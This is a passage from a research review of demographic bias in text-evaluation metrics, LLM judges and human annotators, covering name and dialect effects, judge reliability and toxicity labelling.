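| BERTScore | 6.3 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| MoverScore | 7.8 | 3.4 | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| BLEURT | 14.2 | 4.0 | 27.1 | 7.9 |
| BARTScore | 4.9 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

The difference between old and new metrics is largest for gender. BLEU hardly distinguishes "she" from "he" because neither word is in the reference. For race, METEOR did slightly worse than BERTScore. The points are relative to each metric's range on these sentences, so 7 points here is not a difference of 0.07 in an ordinary BERTScore.

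MoverScore's large differences mostly cancel out, which suggests that it is sensitive to pronouns in general more than it favours stereotypes. A metric that consistently favoured stereotypes would give a higher score to a system that assigns pronouns by stereotype, but it may not produce a gap between women and men, since "she" would gain points next to "nurse" and lose them next to "manager".

The researchers also tried to repair the metrics with adapters, small trainable layers added to the language model without changing the rest of it. They trained each metric to give the same score to two sentences that differed only in gendered words, and used a second set of examples to keep its other scores close to the original. Adapters cut the gender difference from 8.7 to 4.2 for a version of BERTScore based on BERT-base, from 30.0 to 10.5 for BLEURT and from 3.7 to 2.4 for BARTScore. Agreement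 with human ratings of translations barely changed for BERTScore and BARTScore, and improved for BLEURT.

Gender still affected all three more than it affected the word-overlap metrics. The test may also overstate how well the adapters work, since it swaps gendered words much as their training did. The researchers didn't train adapters for the other five attributes.

### Names and dialect in language model annotations

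Many evaluators now ask a language model whether a text is professional or toxic. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested how names and dialect affect the answers. The study collected more than 4 million judgements from 19 models made by nine organisations. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, have since been superseded.

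In the first experiment, the models read 211 short introductions, such as "Hi, I'm {NAME}. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each pair of versions differed only in the name, with a White name in one and an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic name of the same gender in the other. The models answered yes or no to 39 questions, including whether the person was intelligent, aggressive or hireable. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the minority name minus the share for the White name.

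Most of the average gaps that Törnberg highlights are between 1 and 8 percentage points. Black names lowered scores for "self-disciplined" by 6.0 points and raised "aggressive" by 1.2 and "gossipy" by 1.9. Asian names raised "intelligent" by 4.3 points but lowered "confident" by 3.6 and "sociable" by 4.0. Hispanic names raised "poor" by 2.2 points. Some results contradict stereotypes. For example, Arab names lowered "angry" by 2.4 points.

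Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, one for each combination of model, question and group, and only 116 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The case for the remaining effects depends mostly on agreement between models. For example, 18 of the 19 models gave more "aggressive" answers for Black names, although the effect was significant in only one. If the models were independent and each was equally likely to lean either way, that much agreement would occur about once in 13,000 trials. But they aren't independent, because they were all given the same introductions and names and were probably trained on similar text.

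Törnberg also relied partly on embeddings to choose 40 names per group, using each name's cosine similarity to phrases such as "Arab person". The Arab list includes Arlene, Alain and Rajesh, which aren't typically Arab names. Such names may have weakened the measured effects for that group.

The second experiment compared Standard American English with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 confrontational messages in both versions, keeping the content the same, and asked the models 16 questions about them. The effects were much larger than in the first experiment. AAVE lowered "professional tone" by an average of 77.4 points, with a range of 14.5 to 98.8 across models, and "educated speaker" by 68.8. It raised "angry" by 15.3 points and "toxic" by 9.1. In the most extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick classified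 the writer's tone as professional in 93.7% of its answers about the standard texts and in none about the AAVE texts.

In the experiment with names, all 19 models rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 7.6 and 3.1 points on average. But in the dialect experiment, all 19 rated AAVE writers as less hireable, by 30.5 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models against name-based hiring discrimination, which is easy to audit, and that the training overcorrected. The study didn't compare models before and after such training, so this is a guess. An audit that tested hireability using only names would have missed the lower ratings for AAVE writers.

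The AAVE texts in the dialect experiment came from applying a list of grammatical features to standard sentences, and real writers may use fewer of those features at once. Each model also received ten texts at a time, usually with both dialects in the same batch, which may have made the gaps larger. Some people use "professional tone" to mean standard English, so whether the gap on that label is an error depends partly on the evaluator's definition. Definitions are a much weaker defence for the gap on "toxic", or for Llama 4 Maverick associating 22% of the AAVE texts, and none of the standard ones, with prison. Both experiments used American cues, so the results may not carry over to other countries.

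### From a shift in scores to a false gap

A shift roughly adds to any real gap, although rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. The table applies Törnberg's averages to an evaluation with no real gap and to one where the minority group or dialect is really 5 points worse off.

| Cue and judgement | Measured gap, no real gap | Measured gap, group 5 points worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Black name, "aggressive" | +1.2 | +6.2 |
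| Black name, "self-disciplined" | −6.0 | −11.0 |
| Arab name, "hireable" | +7.6 | +2.6 |
| AAVE, "toxic" | +9.1 | +14.1 |
| AAVE, "hireable" | −30.5 | −35.5 |
| AAVE, "professional tone" | −77.4 | −82.4 |

In the third row, the measuring model turns a real disadvantage into an apparent advantage. The false gap of 1.2 points in the first row would usually be too small to distinguish from random error with 1,000 texts per group, since that error can easily reach 4 points when rates are near 50%. With 100,000 texts per group, random error falls below half a point and the same gap becomes highly statistically significant.

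Dialect matters even when it appears in only some of the outputs. Suppose an evaluator compares a chatbot's answers to people who write in AAVE and people who write in standard English, and the chatbot uses AAVE in a tenth of its answers to the first group. At Törnberg's average effect for dialect, this alone would create a gap of about 7.7 points in professional tone, as large as the biggest average effect of a name.

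### Changes that any edit would cause

Language models often change an answer after an edit that should make no difference, so a changed answer after a name swap isn't necessarily a reaction to the group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions given to DeepSeek-R1, and the answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference is small enough to be chance. They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. This test is strict, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning too.

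The same method can still find a real effect. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a clearly significant shift. But the model usually favored one answer so strongly that the shift did not change it, and swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. An evaluator who uses only the final answers would therefore see almost no gap, while one who averages the underlying scores would see a small one.

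Another baseline is how often a model's answer changes when the same question is repeated. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that gemma3's rating of pain severity changed in 10.0% of name swaps, compared with 7.1% of repeats. For three other models, qwen3, ministral-3 and llama3.2, swaps changed the rating no more often than repeats did. Gemma3's average ratings for 16 names ranged only from 7.67 to 7.83, and the lowest was for a White man's name.

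Törnberg's gaps are less exposed to this problem because they average over 40 names per group and keep the direction of each change. But each pair compared a minority name with a White one, so the experiment doesn't show how much the answers vary between two White names. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes a swap within one group, replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", both Black women's names.

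### Demographic cues in quality scores

An author's stated identity can change quality scores, even though it has no bearing on whether an answer is good. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the largest effects in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and added a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the better answer only. Across 18 judges, gender cues overturned 8.9% to 35.2% of the correct verdicts, and race cues overturned 12.7% to 55.0%. A judge that had been right about 84% of pairs and lost 35% of those verdicts would be right about only 54%, not counting any errors that the cue happened to correct.

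These figures probably overstate the reaction to gender and race. An answer to a maths question that begins with "I am a woman" is odd, and a judge might mark down any irrelevant opening. Zhou and colleagues don't compare "I am a woman" with "I am a man", and an evaluator would need that comparison to predict a gap between the two. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check that the better answer was still better, and kept only 327 of 500 pairs for gender and 297 of 500 for race. If Gemini also reacted to the cues, this step removed some of the pairs in which the cues mattered.

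Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, avoided the first problem by labelling both answers, one as written by a man and the other by a woman, and then swapping the labels. Across six judges and two sets of 100 pairs, the swap changed how often a judge chose the first answer by between −6 and +4 points, with no consistent preference for either gender. The labels "Black" and "White" also had small and mixed effects. "Educated" and "uneducated" had much larger ones, up to 74 points for Qwen3-235B on creative writing. The models in Törnberg's study rated AAVE writers as far less educated, so a judge might penalise a group through perceived education even if it ignores an explicit label for race.

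The clearest shift in a consistent direction comes from a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another system on the scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave one such model identical answers and changed only the race or gender in the prompt. Scores averaged 0.243 higher with the White prompt than with the Black one, and 0.236 higher with the male prompt than with the female one. Even answers written for the Black prompt scored 0.153 higher with the White prompt, so a better fit between answer and prompt can't explain the whole shift. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the same reward model separated better answers from worse ones by 4.36 points on average. A shift of 0.243 is about 6% of that, enough to reverse close decisions but few others.

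Bias may affect scores less when the criteria are more concrete. *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate how specific and actionable sports feedback was, and the scores were the same with male and female pronouns. That test had only 20 texts, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

To find the cause, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, compared a judge's internal activations for the same answer with and without cues such as a statement about the author's identity. Each type of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift to answers without a cue reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it restored the original scores. Their example of a negative identity was "an extremist", so the experiment doesn't establish that gender or race works the same way.

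Newer models still score text differently depending on the name attached, but not in a consistent direction. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to grade the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, and changed only the name in the filename. "Chen" scored between 0 and 0.05 points lower than "Sergey" on average, depending on the model. For single documents, the difference ranged from −0.35 to +0.24, both from Gemini. Popov tested only one Asian and one non-Asian name, so the results may reflect those two names more than Asian and non-Asian names in general.

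Averaging over many different documents would remove most of such an effect. But an evaluation that uses a single prompt could show a gap of roughly a quarter to a third of a point, in either direction, even with the 152 grades that Popov collected for each version.

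## Language models asked whether an answer is biased

The measuring models in the previous section score a property such as warmth or toxicity, and the evaluator infers bias from differences in scores between groups. Many evaluations now ask a language model judge directly whether an answer is biased. The judge must then determine both what counts as bias and whether the answer contains any.

### From a loaded question to a share of biased answers

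Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, used a typical procedure. A language model first wrote loaded questions, such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?" The team dropped any that closely resembled earlier ones, which left about 350 on gender and 350 on nationality, and put them to each system under test. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, received each question with the system's answer and a rubric (written marking instructions). The rubric told it to classify the answer as biased or unbiased, name the affected group, give a reason, and rate the answer from 0 (extremely biased) to 10 (entirely unbiased). Any rating below 6 counted as biased, so a system's result was

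share of biased answers = (answers rated below 6) / (all answers)

The associations the judge learned about a group in training can affect its classification and rating. The rubric names stereotyping and harmful generalisation as kinds of bias but doesn't list the stereotypes, so the judge has to recognise them from what it learned in training. If an association was common in the training text, the judge may treat an answer that repeats it as factual. The rubric's four marked examples, rated 10, 1, 3 and 2, illustrate clear cases but give no guidance near the cut-off of 6, where a small difference in rating changes the verdict.

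Suppose a chatbot's answers about groups A and B are equally biased, but the judge finds stereotypes about B slightly more acceptable and rates every answer about B one point higher. Of 100 answers about A, 20 get a rating of 4, 30 get a 5, 10 get a 6 and 40 get a 9. The false gap then depends on the cut-off:

| Ratings that count as biased | Group A | Group B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
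| Below 6 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Below 7 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Below 8 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Berrayana and colleagues chose 6 as the cutoff after reading some of the answers. They wanted to count as biased an answer rated 5, which pointed out that not all men are unfaithful and then discussed why men may be more unfaithful. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

It also undermines their argument for preferring the share of biased answers to the average rating, which is that an average can hide extremes. In their example, model A gets 0 for half its answers and 10 for the other half, while model B gets 5 every time, so both average 5. They expect the share to penalise model A. But with a cut-off of 6, all of B's answers fall below it and count as biased, while only half of A's do, so B comes out worse. With a cut-off of 5, B would have no biased answers.

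Other rubrics leave less for the judge to decide. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tells the judge which stereotype each conversation is about and asks for a yes or no on whether the answer is biased. An answer counts as biased if it endorses the stereotype, or if it justifies or normalises it without stating it. An answer that mentions the stereotype only to call it wrong does not. The judge doesn't have to work out which stereotype to look for, but it still has to decide whether a generalisation is factual or unfair.

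Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, found that judges tend to mistake acknowledging a bias for showing it. Their judge therefore compares answers to the same question for different groups and gives separate scores for bias, for whether the difference is relevant to the question, for acknowledgement and for refusal. The team multiplies these together:

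score = bias × (6 − relevance)/5 × (6 − acknowledgement)/5 × (1 − refusal/2)

The first three are rated from 1 to 5, and refusal from 0 to 1. A set of answers rated 4 for bias and the minimum for everything else scores 4. If the answers openly discuss the bias and are rated 4 for acknowledgement, the score drops to 1.6, below the 1.8 the team required to count a question as eliciting bias.

### Three rankings of the same five models

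Berrayana and colleagues tested whether a judge would rank models in the same order as other methods. They compared Flan-T5-XL, Granite 3 8B, Mistral Large and two sizes of Llama 3.1 using three methods. Each method covered the same social groups, including the same 31 nationalities.

The first method was BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in which a model's choice of answer can reveal a stereotype. A higher share of correct answers counted as less bias. The second method was the judge. The third put different names or nationalities into the same ten templates and used a BERT classifier to compare the sentiment of the resulting texts.

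The models' rankings differed a lot between measures. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment, while Mistral Large did well only on BBQ. On gender, Flan-T5-XL came first with the judge and last on sentiment. Even with the same judge, Llama 3.1 8B was above average on nationality and below average on gender.

Cautious answers may explain part of this. In one BBQ question, the writer describes a British and an Iranian friend at a party and wishes only the Iranian had come, because the other was rude to everyone. Asked who the rude guest is, Llama answered "Not answerable", which BBQ marks as wrong. Berrayana and colleagues find the answer defensible, since one rude evening doesn't make someone a rude person. It could also be a reading error. Either way, the answer lowers the model's fairness score without being evidence of a stereotype about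 British people. A judge or a sentiment classifier would tend to reward the same caution.

The judge's ratings were also inconsistent, and a short answer that accepts a stereotype can score higher than a longer one that puts it in context. Flan-T5-XL answered the question "Why are men obsessed with sports?" with "They are competitive", which got 7 and passed. Llama described the obsession as a complex phenomenon with historical, social, cultural and psychological causes, and its answer got 5, which counted as biased. Berrayana and colleagues suspect that the word "obsession", which Llama had taken from the question, lowered the score.

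In the sentiment method, a model's score depends on the largest distance between any two groups, and 31 nationalities make 465 pairs. The 300 prompts gave only about ten texts per nationality, so the largest of the 465 distances could easily be due to chance.

Llama 3.1 70B was both the judge and one of the five models judged, and Llama 3.1 8B is a smaller model from the same family. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, so the choice of judge could have favored both Llama models. The study used only one judge, so the size of any such effect can't be estimated.

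*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also used one of the models it tested, GPT-5.4-mini, as a judge, which allows a rough check of whether the judge favoured its own answers. The study gave seven models seven tasks and computed the share of answered prompts in which each model chose or wrote something stereotypical. Simple rules scored four of the tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini judged the other three. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of stereotypes on all three tasks it judged, but on none of the four scored by rules. This could be because it overlooked its own stereotypes, but the judged tasks were also the open-ended ones, where it may really have done better. It did not obviously favour GPT-5.4-nano, a model from the same family, whose answers in sentence completion were rated stereotypical 92% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-5.4-mini.

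Five models are enough to show that a good rank on one method doesn't guarantee a good rank on another, but too few to show how closely the methods agree in general. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and even if two rankings differed only by swapping two neighbours, their agreement would not be statistically significant (p = 0.08). Berrayana and colleagues also report standardised scores, which spread the models out even if their original scores were almost equal. With 350 questions, chance alone can move a share of biased answers by about 5 percentage points.

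A larger comparison supports this. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared 21 models' answers to 234 ordinary questions and 2,106 versions that mentioned a disability. For each of three measures, it reported how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse. The measures were regard, sentiment based on a word list, and a judge's rating of accuracy and usefulness. Across the models, the published percentages give rank correlations of −0.26 between regard and sentiment, −0.15 between regard and the judge, and 0.29 between sentiment and the judge. None differs significantly from zero. Phi-4 ranked worst on regard and best on sentiment.

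However, the judge in that study rated the quality of answers rather than their bias, so its ratings need not agree with the other two measures. The results for regard and sentiment are also mostly between 50% and 60%. Random variation alone would make nearly half the disability answers score worse, so many of the differences between models may be noise.

### Where models and people disagree about harm

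A judge's leniency towards a particular kind of stereotype is hard to detect from rankings. It is easier to detect when people and models rate the same stereotypes. Both rated the 1,580 associations that Le Jeune and colleagues found in stories by 23 models. About eight people rated each association, saying how strongly they agreed that it reinforces a harmful stereotype.

Besides income, education, employment and religion, the models also underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, political orientation, marital status, immigration status and whether someone lives in a city. They overrated the harm of stereotypes about gender. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training, which may have made the models stricter about it, but they did not test this explanation. They counted each association under both of its attributes, so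 a link between low income and gender affects the averages for both income and gender.

These differences are small, but they can change which associations count as harmful. The study calls an association harmful if its median human rating is at least 4, and 15% of the associations meet that cut-off. If models replaced the panel and the cut-off stayed the same, some stereotypes about income that people rate just above 4 would no longer count as harmful, while some about gender that people rate just below 4 would. Models also gave the top rating of 5 only about a third as often as people did.

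The models disagreed with each other less than the people did, so averaging several of them would not remove the error. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for how much a majority vote helps when judges share errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right only 81.6% of the time.

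Changing the judge can still raise or lower the ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 120 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale on tests of sentiment and toxicity. The combinations agreed very closely (0.96 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But each model tended to rate either too high or too low on both tests, and the choice of model shifted the average error by up to 0.39 points for sentiment and 0.53 for toxicity. A shift of that size could move many answers across a cut-off.

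### Typos that turn neutral verdicts into biased ones

Judges can also react to features of a text that have nothing to do with bias. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,822 answers to questions about two named people. In one example, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is "Who lacked the stamina?" The judge decides whether the answer supports the first person, the second or neither. The paper counts "neither" as neutral and a choice of either person as biased.

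They compared each judge's verdicts on the clean answers with its verdicts on the same answers after adding one of five kinds of noise: typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation, informal spelling with particles such as "lah" and "yaar" from other varieties of English, and a combination of the first three. The table shows the results at the noise level they consider closest to real messages.

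| Judge | Verdicts changed by combined noise | Typos: neutral to biased / biased to neutral | Combined noise: neutral to biased / biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.8% | 31 / 9 | 36 / 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 30 / 24 | 28 / 38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.3% | 112 / 20 | 178 / 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3% | 240 / 2 | 288 / 0 |

With typos, Llama changed a neutral verdict to a biased one 120 times as often as the reverse. Only 55% of its verdicts on the clean text were neutral, so having more neutral verdicts to change doesn't explain the difference. The answers came from 42 questions with different names, and under combined noise the shift towards "biased" appeared in 41 of them, so a few odd questions didn't cause it either. GPT-5.4 changed its verdicts about equally often in each direction.

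Ryu and colleagues suggest that the judge must understand the whole answer to give a neutral verdict, but can choose a person from only a fragment. This explanation fits the results, though they did not test it directly.

Typos made Llama return a verdict of "biased" about 6 percentage points more often. An evaluator who used Llama to compare texts from two groups could therefore report a gap of that size where none exists, if only one group's texts contained typos. Adding particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English changed 12.0% of Llama's verdicts, compared with 10.6% for the same informal spelling with fillers such as "lol". Speakers of those varieties could be affected too, although the test did not include the grammar of those varieties. Across the four judges, combined noise changed 10.2% of neutral verdicts about religion to "biased", the highest rate of the seven topics.

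Ryu and colleagues measured how stable the verdicts were, but did not check whether the verdicts on clean text were right or whether the person the judge chose was the one the stereotype would target. A judge might also have matched a misspelled name to the wrong person, an error that has little to do with bias. The combined noise may also be less realistic than described. The team based its intensity on a finding that about a quarter of the words in real text messages have non-standard spelling, but the noise altered 47% of the words and word parts.

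Judges aren't perfectly consistent on clean text either. When Kumar and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini twice on the same 200 answers, 94% of the answers got the same stereotype label both times. Most of those whose label changed were long and close to the cut-off.

### How well judges agree with people

Several studies have found that judges agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. Most measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

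kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kumar and colleagues had two people label whether 150 answers contained a stereotype. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87 between the two people and 0.79 between them and the judge. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a benchmark of gender bias in stories about relationships, used four annotators to label 100 stories. Its two judges matched the majority label 69% to 86% of the time, depending on the question. Hida and colleagues had three people label 125 answers and found that the people agreed with the judge about as much as with each other on AC1, an agreement measure designed for data in which one label is much more common.

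The best result comes from Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. They gave models two equally qualified candidates from different groups, and their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only had to say which candidate the model had favoured, if either. In two checks of 720 answers each, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.8% and with a judge from another company on 99.2%.

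| Study | What the judge decides | Answers checked | Between people | Between people and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues | Which candidate did better | 720 | one annotator | kappa 0.98 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Whether there is a stereotype | 150 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.79 |
| Hida and colleagues | Whether an answer is biased | 125 | AC1 0.76 | AC1 0.70 |
| *From Individuals to Interactions* | Three features of a story | 100 | kappa 0.68–0.71 | 69–86% correct |

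This is good evidence that judges can apply a clear rubric. The task in Bhargava and colleagues' study also shows one way to keep the judge's bias about a group out of the result, which is to have the judge record what happened to each candidate and let the evaluator decide afterwards whether it was unfair. This separation isn't possible when the question is whether a story demeans someone.

The figures for less clear-cut questions are harder to interpret. In Hida and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with the majority of the three people on 79% of answers, which gives an AC1 of 0.70 but a kappa of only 0.31. The two measures differ because most answers were not biased. The published figures imply that the judge and the majority both called an answer biased in only about 10 of the 125 cases and disagreed in 26. A judge that never found bias would have agreed with the majority about as often.

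Hida and colleagues then showed annotators the judge's label and reasoning for the cases where they had disagreed with it. Most changed their minds, and agreement with the judge rose to 97%. Some had probably overlooked something, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer. The team therefore does not treat the 97% as independent evidence.

A judge can appear to agree with people more than they agree with each other. This happened in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which compared a judge's ratings of 198 answers for technicality and helpfulness with the average of three human ratings. Averaging removes some of the raters' random error. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.4, one person's ratings will correlate at about 0.52 with the average of three others, without being any more accurate.

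The people in these checks were often the researchers themselves, including both annotators for Kumar and colleagues, all three for Hida and colleagues, and four of the five in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*. People who helped design a study are likely to interpret its rubric the same way. Staab and colleagues instead recruited 47 participants, and report that their judge's scores correlated well with the participants' ratings.

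### What the average hides

A judge can have high average agreement with human labels and still make more errors for some groups than for others, and these checks are too small to rule that out. The 150 answers that Kumar and colleagues checked covered nine kinds of bias, or about 17 for each kind, and most kinds included at least four groups. An evaluator would need roughly 200 labelled answers per group to have a good chance of detecting that a judge is wrong about 10% of answers for one group and 20% for another. Törnberg concludes that the usual comparison with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal the effects of names and dialect described in the previous section.

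Agreement also depends on whose labels the evaluator uses. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open models with 971 annotators who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. They compared distributions of ratings because an average can hide disagreement. In one example, four men and four women gave a comment the same average rating for offensiveness, but the men all chose one of two ratings near the middle of the scale, while two of the women found it not offensive at all and one found it very offensive.

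The similarity measure is 1 if a model spreads its ratings exactly as a group of annotators does, and 0 if all the model's ratings are at one end of the scale and all the group's are at the other. Most models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and all matched college-educated annotators best. Gender made almost no difference. Among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as judges, the average difference between similarity to White annotators and similarity to Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of a model's ratings one step along the five-point scale. The difference is modest, but a check against labels from mostly White annotators would not detect it.

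Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling instruction-trained judge models to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference on average across all groups. But it moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness.

Reading the judge's explanations is not a reliable check either. Marioriyad and colleagues attached labels to answers describing their author, such as by age or ethnicity, and checked whether the judges' explanations mentioned them. Age labels changed the verdicts considerably, but the explanations almost never mentioned them. Some judges mentioned ethnicity labels, although these had little consistent effect on their verdicts.

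## Human labels and the limits of any reference standard

The previous section compared language model judges with people, and the results depended on which people were used. If human annotators hold the same stereotypes as the measuring model, replacing the model with people won't remove those stereotypes. The best evidence comes from toxicity labeling, because researchers have run several experiments on the annotators.

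### Dialect and toxicity labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used a word-based detector to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). That likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

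They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of AAVE tweets and 9.0% of tweets in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on AAVE tweets (94.3%, compared with 87.5% on white-aligned tweets), probably because annotators had called most of the AAVE tweets offensive.

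These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. The researchers who built the smaller collection had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, so the AAVE tweets they found may have been unusually offensive. To test the annotators directly, Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets and collected five labels per tweet from each of three separate groups of workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAVE tweets.

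| Information given | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the tweet-only group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on "offensive to you". Changing the instructions lowered the rate for the same tweets by up to 12.4 points, more than many of the gaps that fairness evaluations report.

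The experiment doesn't establish which labels are right. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But some of the original labels probably came from misunderstanding the dialect, a mistake that information about the dialect can correct. The toxicity classifier Perspective API, which was trained on crowdworkers' labels, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although AAVE speakers understand both as harmless.

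### Annotators' attitudes and identities

Annotators who understand a post equally well can still disagree about whether it is racist. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts and answer questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAVE and five contained swearwords.

Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which includes denying that racial inequality exists, rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation between annotators. The annotators' race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. A panel balanced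 by race could therefore still give quite different labels depending on its members' attitudes.

For the AAVE posts, the correlation between annotators' racist beliefs and their ratings of racism was only 0.09, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they rated the posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated AAVE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

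The same study compared the annotators' ratings with Perspective API's scores. On anti-Black posts, the API's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), so it is only weak evidence that the classifier learned one group's view.

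Newer work gives a mixed picture of how much demographics matter. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four collections of labels for harmful language. Their statistical model gives every annotator and every text its own baseline, because otherwise a few strict annotators who happen to belong to one group can look like a group difference. In two of the collections, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. In one collection, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals.

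Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real ones. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) used a different test and linked polarised toxicity labels to annotators' ethnicity in three of four datasets.

### What a more diverse panel changes

Maurer and colleagues also tested whether a second panel with a similar demographic mix would behave like the first. They randomly split 4,309 annotators who had labelled the same comments into two groups. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both groups. An evaluator who matches a panel to the population by age, gender and country can still get patterns that another matched panel would not reproduce.

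A larger panel doesn't necessarily reach a consensus either. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a safety dataset with 123 labels per item and a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Another option is to ask the people a text is about. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 annotators to label 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Asian people and women. Each post was rated by three members of the group it was about and three non-members. In 27.5% of cases, the two sides disagreed about whether the post was toxic.

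Individual annotators agreed only moderately, with an alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group. At that level, two panels of three people from the same population would disagree on roughly a fifth of posts, so much of the 27.5% may be ordinary disagreement. The direction of the differences is more informative. Non-members rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic, so an evaluator can't correct for the differences by making every non-member's rating stricter.

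Context also affected the labels. When Suvarna and colleagues added invented comments before and after posts, the labels on some of those about Muslims, women and Black people changed from harmless to toxic, while labels on posts about the other groups tended to change the other way.

Suvarna and colleagues treat group members' labels as correct. They have good reasons, since members bear the harm and are more likely to recognise reclaimed language, but this is still a choice about whose judgement counts. If 60% of a group's members and 20% of everyone else find a story demeaning, then on average 24% of a panel with 10% members would find it demeaning, compared with 40% of a panel with 50% members. Even if both panels reported their views perfectly, the evaluator would still have to choose between them.

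### Checking labels against other labels

Evaluators check a measuring model against human labels, but those labels need checking too. Asking experts or a larger panel produces more labels that someone could question in the same way.

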